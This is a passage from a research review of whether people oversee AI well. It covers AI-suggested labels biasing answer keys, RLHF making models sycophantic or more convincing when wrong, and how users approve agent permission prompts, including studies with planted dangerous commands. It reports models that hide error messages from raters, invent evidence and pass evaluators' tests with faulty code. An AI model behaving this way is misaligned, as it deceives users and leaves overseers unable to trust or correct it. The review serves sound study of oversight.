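Giving people only the items on which the AI is unsure works if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that, on the transcripts of possible deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Human judgement might have been especially useful there, because in one of the three deception datasets people tended to notice attempts to manipulate the user, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. But a system that relied on the AI's confidence would have no basis for choosing which transcripts to show people.

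Xu and colleagues also tried having the AI divide each item into smaller questions, pass the ones it was unsure of to a person, and assemble the final answer. This worked fairly well for questions that required looking up several facts, but it failed on all 17 deception items. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the transcript into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

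The people involved had not conformed to a verdict, and the AI gave the final wrong answer. But an overseer who sees only the questions an AI has chosen can miss a danger without ever having to disagree with the AI.

### Suggested labels and a moving answer key

Fact-checking has right answers, so researchers can measure whether AI help makes raters more or less accurate. In more subjective work, the raters' own judgements often serve as the answer key. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied how AI suggestions affect answer keys made this way. They recruited 410 people online to label quotes from community discussions, mostly conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines. For each New York quote, annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" or "Mistrust or Skepticism".

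Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form. The table covers the New York quotes, and its ranges span the results for the three kinds of display.

| Share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose | No suggestions | With suggestions |
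|---|---|---|
| At least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

People found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew an AI had made them. They took longer with suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 without, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. With suggestions, they also felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better, but their failure rate on test questions with widely agreed answers did not change significantly.

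Suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show about the community. Without AI help, "Basing decisions on data" applied to four of the 200 quotes and was the rarest of the personal motives for getting vaccinated. With GPT-4's suggestions, it applied to 19 and tied for second most common. A health department that read the assisted labels could reach a different conclusion about how to persuade people.

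The assisted labels may have been better. Remembering 20 labels is difficult, and a suggestion may have reminded people of one they would otherwise have missed. But the study had no independent right answers to check the labels against, so there is no way to tell. For the same reason, the new labels can't be used to test GPT-4.

An AI can score higher when the answer key consists of labels people chose after seeing its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model applies labels it shouldn't or misses labels it should apply. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels people had chosen on their own and 0.79 against labels they had chosen after seeing its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were identical in both cases, so the entire increase came from the change in the answer key. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its suggestions.

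A second model would not have been a neutral judge either, because Llama's labels matched GPT-4's more closely (0.62) than either model's labels matched those of unaided people.

Assisted ratings would inflate the AI's measured accuracy in fact-checking too, if developers used them to evaluate it. On Google DeepMind's 280 low-confidence sentences, where the AI was least reliable, it was right 60.5% of the time. A rater without help would agree with it on about 58%, close to its real accuracy. A rater who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict would agree on about 74%. Developers who took the assisted ratings as the truth would overestimate the AI's accuracy on these sentences by more than 13 percentage points.

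The usual quality checks would not reveal the problem. Researchers often treat agreement among raters as a sign that their labels are reliable, but raters who have seen the same suggestion tend to agree whether or not it is right. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, raters supported GPT-4's labels most unanimously when the display had already highlighted them.

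## Does training on human approval make models better at winning undeserved approval?

A rater may approve a wrong answer because it sounds confident. If developers train a model on thousands of such approvals, the model may learn to write more answers that mislead raters in the same way. Later raters would then have a harder job, because training would have favoured answers that mislead people like them.

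### How a small bias grows

The formula given earlier, which turns the gap between two answers' scores into the chance that raters prefer one of them, is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose raters' choices imply that being correct adds 1 point to an answer's score and sounding assertive adds 1.5. A wrong but assertive answer scores 1.5, and a correct but hedged one scores 1. The gap is 0.5, so the chance that raters prefer the wrong answer is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%.

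When two answers are equally assertive, raters pick the correct one 73% of the time, so a model that knows the answer does best under this reward by stating it assertively. A model that doesn't know the answer can also gain 1.5 points by sounding sure. Training on this reward therefore teaches the model to be assertive about everything, so raters can no longer use its tone to decide which answers to check.

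How far training exaggerates a bias depends on how hard it pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is the strength of the push towards high scores. Suppose that 58% of the time, about as often as in one of the datasets described earlier, raters prefer an answer that wrongly agrees with the user. The score gap is then ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32 points. If a model starts out agreeing with half of users' misconceptions and its answers are otherwise equally good, it will agree with 58% of them at β = 1. Stronger training on the same mild preference raises this to 83% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10.

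The result also depends on how often the model agreed with misconceptions before training. If it had agreed with only 1% of them, it would agree with about 5% at β = 5. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training barely affects a model that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes.

They also show that under light training, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under heavy training, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so a few exceptionally appealing wrong answers can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

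Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three openly available reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

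They then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic where it scored correction higher. The overall effect on a chatbot therefore depends on which kind of question is more common and how large the gaps in score are.

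The 30% to 40% figure is rough. Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting answers, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have scored the agreeing answers higher for their encouraging style rather than for the agreement itself. Their questions also include some like "What is your favorite color?", where there is little wrong with agreeing with the user.

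### A higher score for the same answer

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the link between confidence and reward more directly. They added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to answers from a standard test set for reward models and changed nothing else. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, whether the answer was good or bad. When the researchers gave the worse of two answers a high confidence score and the better one a low score, the reward models preferred the worse answer much more often than before.

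On a set of common-sense questions, two models stated a range of confidence levels before preference training but mostly chose levels near the top of the scale afterward.

Raters may not have taught the reward models this preference. The data used to train reward models rarely contains stated confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues point out, which means few raters can have rewarded such scores directly. The reward models may have generalised from a preference for assertive prose, but the experiment didn't test that. More confidence also doesn't always mean worse calibration. In the main experiments, ordinary training lowered a Llama model's calibration error in most tests, partly because its answers became more accurate, and had little effect on a Mistral model's.

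### When raters can't see what happened

In the examples so far, raters could in principle have caught the mistake by reading carefully. But when an AI agent runs commands or browses the web, its raters may see only a summary of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies what RLHF does in that case.

In the paper's main example, an AI tries to install software and a person judges it from a log. The AI can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, with simpler numbers than the paper's, that the person values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −10, and no attempt at 0. When she sees a log with no errors and no installation, she thinks there is a probability p that the AI hid a failure, so she rates that log −10p. A log that shows the failure gets −5. Hiding the errors therefore earns a better rating whenever p is below one half, even though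 she considers a hidden failure twice as bad as a visible one.

Lang and colleagues proved a general result about such cases. Call the value a person would assign with full information the true value, and the value she assigns from what she sees the apparent value. RLHF trains the AI to maximise apparent value. If the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. Apparent value minus true value is therefore larger for the behaviour that looks best, so the person must overestimate the AI's work more, underestimate it less, or both.

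They call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation". The other failure, "overjustification", is spending too much effort on making good work visible. They compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. An AI might similarly fill its logs with detail that the person evaluating it would rather not read, because without that detail she might assume the AI had done nothing.

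The theorem also covers methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. It doesn't predict how large either failure will be, and it assumes a person who weighs probabilities consistently. Lang and colleagues tested it only with simulated people in small examples. They note that the problem disappears in the unrealistic case where the person knows exactly how the AI behaves, because she would discount a clean log by the right amount.

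This kind of undeserved approval requires no conformity, since the evidence against the AI's work never reaches the person.

### An experiment with human evaluators

A reward model can overrate answers that wouldn't fool a person. So in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the same model's answers on two tasks, before and after RLHF.

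In the first, a language model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. The researchers trained Llama 2 with two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of arguments in this task and the other on users' votes in Chatbot Arena.

The second task was to write a Python program for a difficult problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34. The researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they first watched how people checked programs. People wrote about 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's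 verdicts.

Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to the story questions. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each story question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice, and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

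RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, and how often people's verdicts were mistaken overall.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Mistaken verdicts, before → after |
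|---|---|---|
| Stories, evaluations from this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

With the first reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't explain the results. Carelessness doesn't explain them either, because people used the full three minutes on story questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540).

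The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. Both versions of the story model invented evidence. The earlier version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained version argued consistently, and the quotations and figures it made up were more plausible. In one case of informational influence based on false information, an evaluator accepted such an argument and wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

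The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied on running their own tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but that version's programs often failed the evaluator's first test.

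For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### What the training code did

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran this experiment's code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that it had cut each story to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored each argument without the story, using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

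Under these conditions, the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether it had, so there was little to reward except persuasive writing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and to argue for whichever answer had that letter.

They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result must therefore also have depended on something other than the missing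 text.

Wen and colleagues defended their design in their reply to the critics. They said that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source, and they pointed out that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either.

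The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model being trained. Real raters often can't read every source, and a reward model that learns from their choices may reward plausibility. But according to Chandna and colleagues, the judges in the earlier research had other help in deciding whether an argument was correct. A developer who noticed that a model was answering questions about stories it hadn't read would also fix the problem rather than continue training. The original paper mentions neither the cuts nor the missing stories, and it presents the training as standard practice.

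The critique repaired only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The repaired model is right more often, but it still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has tested how convincing those wrong answers are.

A model can become more accurate while its errors become more persuasive. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the repaired training, while the share of wrong answers that people approve rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. People would then approve about 20 wrong answers in every hundred answers, down from about 24, so the model would be better overall. But they would catch only three in ten of its mistakes, instead of just over half.

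The critique applies less to the programming result. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read. But the reward depended on whether a program passed real tests, and the model learned to pass simple tests, which the evaluators also relied on. However, the programming result comes from only ten evaluators and is borderline significant (p = 0.049).

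*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% from the baseline. In tests of political neutrality, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and "paltering" (misleading people with literally true statements). But this doesn't show that the misleading language earned the higher ratings, because RLHF may also have improved the answers.

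### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case outside the laboratory involves ratings from users rather than paid raters. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

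In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

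The user test was poorly suited to finding the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage, which largely reflect the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. If users like being agreed with, a model trained on their approval will do well in such a test whether or not it has improved. The expert testers had a better chance of noticing the problem because they judged the model against OpenAI's own standards for its behaviour.

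OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and the company published no experiment that removed them one at a time. User feedback therefore probably contributed to what happened, but how much is unknown.

Users may also be more biased than paid raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people partly favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, sycophancy should increase most when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, as ChatGPT's users do. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this conjecture. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how much training on paid raters' judgements does so.

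### Sycophancy without human raters

Experiments with OLMo 3, an open model, show that preference training can make a model more sycophantic through no fault of the people who supplied the preferences. One stage of OLMo 3's training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during this stage and stayed high afterwards.

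In most of these pairs, a large AI model had written the "better" answer and a much smaller one the "worse" answer. In others, a GPT model had judged which answer was better. People hadn't chosen the better answer in either case. Training OLMo 3 only on the pairs from a large and a small model increased its sycophancy more than the full data did, while training it only on the GPT-judged pairs increased it less than half as much as the full data did. The more sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred answers was, compared with the model that wrote the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained model became.

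*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) searched the data for the source of this increase. An AI judge labelled the preferred and rejected replies for sycophancy, but the paper found no signal that could explain it. A developer who inspected the same data for flattering answers might therefore see nothing wrong. The trained model seems to have picked up a tendency of the larger model from answers that didn't visibly show it.

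Other measurements suggest that preference training matters less. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured how often models gave up a right answer to a maths or medical question when a user objected. DPO increased this rate by only 3.3 percentage points in OLMo 3, and preference training reduced it in Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. On questions of opinion, preference training increased sycophancy by 7.2 points in Tülu 3 and did not change it in SmolLM3.

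*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which compares 13 models from before and after these later stages of training, attributes some of the disagreement to how researchers measure sycophancy. Many count how often a model changes its answer. That number depends on how strongly the user's claim influences the model and how confident the model already was in its answer. Training after the initial stage mostly changes the model's prior confidence. For example, a user's claim might lower one model's confidence in a right answer from 55% to 31% and another's from 95% to 87%. The claim influenced both models about equally, measured in log-odds, but only the first would change its answer.

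### The missing experiment

Reward models trained on human choices sometimes score a wrong but agreeable answer above a correction, and selecting answers by that score makes sycophancy more common on those questions. If neither the model nor the reward model has access to the evidence, training can also produce wrong answers that people find more convincing. Judging by OpenAI's experience, approval from users has probably had a similar effect in a real product.

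Ordinary training on paid raters' judgements plausibly makes wrong answers harder to catch when the model and the reward model both have the information they need, but this has not been shown. To test it, researchers would need to repeat the human study by Wen and colleagues with properly trained models. One model could learn from raters who had three minutes per answer, and another from raters who had time to read the whole source. If people approved more wrong answers from the first model, even on questions that both models got wrong, the raters' limits would be the likely cause.

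The models in the original study had only about 7 billion parameters, and today's are far more capable. Greater capability could reduce undeserved approval, because a more capable model answers more questions correctly, or increase it, because the model can argue more persuasively for its wrong answers.

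## Do people who approve an AI agent's actions still exercise judgement?

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Before some of these actions, it pauses and shows a person what it is about to do, and the person allows or refuses the action. Unlike raters, who judge finished answers, this person has to judge something that hasn't happened yet, usually in the middle of their own work.

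Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, asked for approval before sensitive steps such as placing an order.

Approval requests add up quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that each user instruction set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Many actions, such as reading a file, need no approval, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that developers still face dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day.

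### How often people say yes

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier figure was 93%, but the two figures may cover different users, so they don't establish a trend. Both exclude requests that users have chosen not to see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

People become more permissive with AI agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. But users who have switched off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop it, so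 interruptions could rise even if they watch no more closely. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. This shows that people don't accept whatever the agent proposes, but it doesn't prove that they check plans for danger, because a plan also offers more to disagree with. They may use their judgement earlier. In the 400,000 sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly found that developers set limits in advance and revise plans with the agent before it starts.

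### Why 97% settles nothing

A high approval rate could mean that nearly all requests are harmless, that overseers are tired of prompts, or that they defer to the agent. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 100 of which would do harm, and three overseers each approve 9,700.

| Overseer | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
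| Reads every request carefully | 90 | 210 | 97% |
| Clicks without reading and refuses 3% at random | 3 | 297 | 97% |
| Trusts the agent on safety and refuses only what she doesn't need | 0 | 300 | 97% |

In general,

approval rate = 1 − [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

where b is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of harmful requests the overseer refuses (the detection rate), and f is the share of harmless requests she refuses. When b is 1%, going from catching nothing to catching everything lowers the approval rate by a single percentage point. Small differences in how often she turns down harmless requests can hide that completely.

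Researchers have to read the detection rate alongside f, because someone who refuses every request catches all the harmful ones. To measure the detection rate, they need to know which requests are harmful, and the simplest way is to plant harmful ones themselves.

### Planted requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognisably dangerous.

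Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual prompts with that classifier. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not harm anything they owned, and developers may be more careful with their own code. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more attentive.

Other experiments found much higher detection rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 unpaid volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts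 of information:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

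The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but overall, people approved far fewer unsafe requests when they could see more of what had happened. This suggests a fourth explanation for bad approvals, that the prompt doesn't contain what the overseer needs to know. Even an alert and independent person can't spot the invoice rows in a request that mentions only report.csv.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones. They clearly distinguished between actions. Thirty let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only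 seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some approvals of overreaching actions may not be errors, since a person might welcome an extra phone call.

The gap between these results and the 13.6% may partly reflect how often bad requests appeared. People who see a suspicious request every second or third time learn to look for them. Anthropic's testers saw a single bad request after a run of ordinary prompts, which is closer to how approvers encounter dangerous requests at work.

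People can also miss faults in an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made the checks fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident.

### Harmless, tired or deferential?

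Most requests are probably harmless. In the study of agent autonomy, a Claude model classified only 0.8% of agents' actions on Anthropic's public platform as irreversible, and even irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are often fine. This could explain most of the 97%, but not why people also approve dangerous commands.

There is good evidence of fatigue. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may have occurred because the people who got through 50 prompts were faster clickers from the start. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. The paper attributes this to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have had to answer. *Let the Agent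 Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, also warns against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

But fatigue is not the whole explanation. Yan's participants approved two in five of the unrequested actions during a session of only 18 prompts. Another group in the same study wrote standing rules beforehand and saw an average of 10.9 prompts, yet approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That figure is inflated because people who had banned a type of action were never asked about it, but it is still 58% if the banned actions are counted as refusals. The group that saw fewer prompts was no stricter, although the comparison is not a clean test because Yan recruited part of that group later, without random assignment.

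General carelessness doesn't explain why developers approve actions without looking closely, either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the rest, and the difference could be due to chance. Developers seem to feel responsible for the code but see approval prompts as interruptions.

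Deference is harder to establish. The best evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. In one case of informational influence, a participant believed the agent's log entry that it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

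To guard against this kind of influence, Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the commands, so the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results its tools returned, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Human approvers usually see the explanations. None of these experiments tested how many bad approvals come from persuasion by showing people the same dangerous command with and without the agent's reasons.

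The planted-request studies can't distinguish overseers who click "approve" without reading, which isn't conformity, from those who read the command, feel uneasy and approve it because they assume the agent knows better. They also didn't test for normative pressure, such as reluctance to keep refusing an agent that asks again.

### What the law assumes

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight as a main safeguard for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Coding agents usually fall outside the high-risk category, but their approval prompts also test whether people who can overrule an AI system exercise judgement.

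Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that they depend on abilities that people have not shown in experiments. Green argues that the policies fail to help and also do harm, because a nominal overseer makes a faulty algorithm look safe and gives its vendor and the agency using it someone else to blame.

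The review predates today's agents and concerns government decisions, but the newer evidence mostly supports its first point. Knowing about the risks, in particular, seems to help little. Among the developers Wu and colleagues studied, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Physicians who had taken a course on evaluating AI answers still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors.

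Defenders of oversight duties can reply that Article 14 requires much more than awareness and places the burden on whoever builds the system. On this view, a prompt that hides the relevant facts shows that the design is bad, but doesn't show what people could do with a better one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take this position in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They agree that current agents wear down the attention and skill that oversight requires, but they want developers and employers to support overseers better. They also argue that someone has to assess an agent's actions as it works, because nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do.

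Hossain and colleagues found that better information cut the share of unsafe requests people approved from 55% to 24%, so design matters a great deal. But people still made these mistakes even though half of all requests were unsafe and nobody had more than a dozen to judge. With better information, they also took twice as long, at 33 seconds per request. At that rate, a hundred requests would take 55 minutes.

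Green and the defenders disagree mainly about who has to prove what. Article 14 sets no minimum share of bad actions that overseers must catch. Green would require government agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm that depends on it. For an approval prompt, that evidence would be the share of planted bad requests that the overseer catches, measured when bad requests are rare and the overseer has already answered fifty others.

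## What reduces the pressure, and at what cost?

Many countermeasures are designed to make people form their own view before they adopt the AI's answer. One kind, the cognitive forcing function, interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think it through. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three on people taking advice from an AI.

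### Making people think first

The researchers showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared at once. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing it, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

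| Design | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing step | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing steps cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. The steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to its wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have made less use of the AI's good suggestions. The averages imply that their accuracy on meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to about 67%. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that asking people to answer first works better than a simple delay.

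Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most effective designs least, but the difference was modest. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or wanted to use it. Only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly on the full task when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy it less improved by a similar amount to them on the part of the task that involved finding the ingredient.

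When an AI is usually right, people who answer before consulting it can do worse than those who consult it first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 designed to work through difficult cases with them. Some used it from the start, while others wrote their own assessment before asking for its opinion. Those who started with the AI averaged 85% and those who answered first averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI averaged 75%. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who answered first scored 8.9 percentage points lower than those who started with the AI. The AI's advice contained no planted errors, so the trial was better suited to showing the drawbacks of answering first than the benefits.

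In the trial, Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that answer influenced it anyway. To get an independent second opinion, a developer may have to hide the person's answer from the AI as well.

The choice of question in a forcing step also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to look for hidden assumptions in the plan reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Adding a question about what would happen if a key step changed brought no further benefit. People still found that second question more helpful, so users' preferences are a poor guide to which questions reduce over-reliance.

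*Who Does What?* (2026) warns that forcing steps can sometimes worsen automation bias. It cites *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), which studied these steps with people who write training data with an AI's help.

### A traffic light for AI advice

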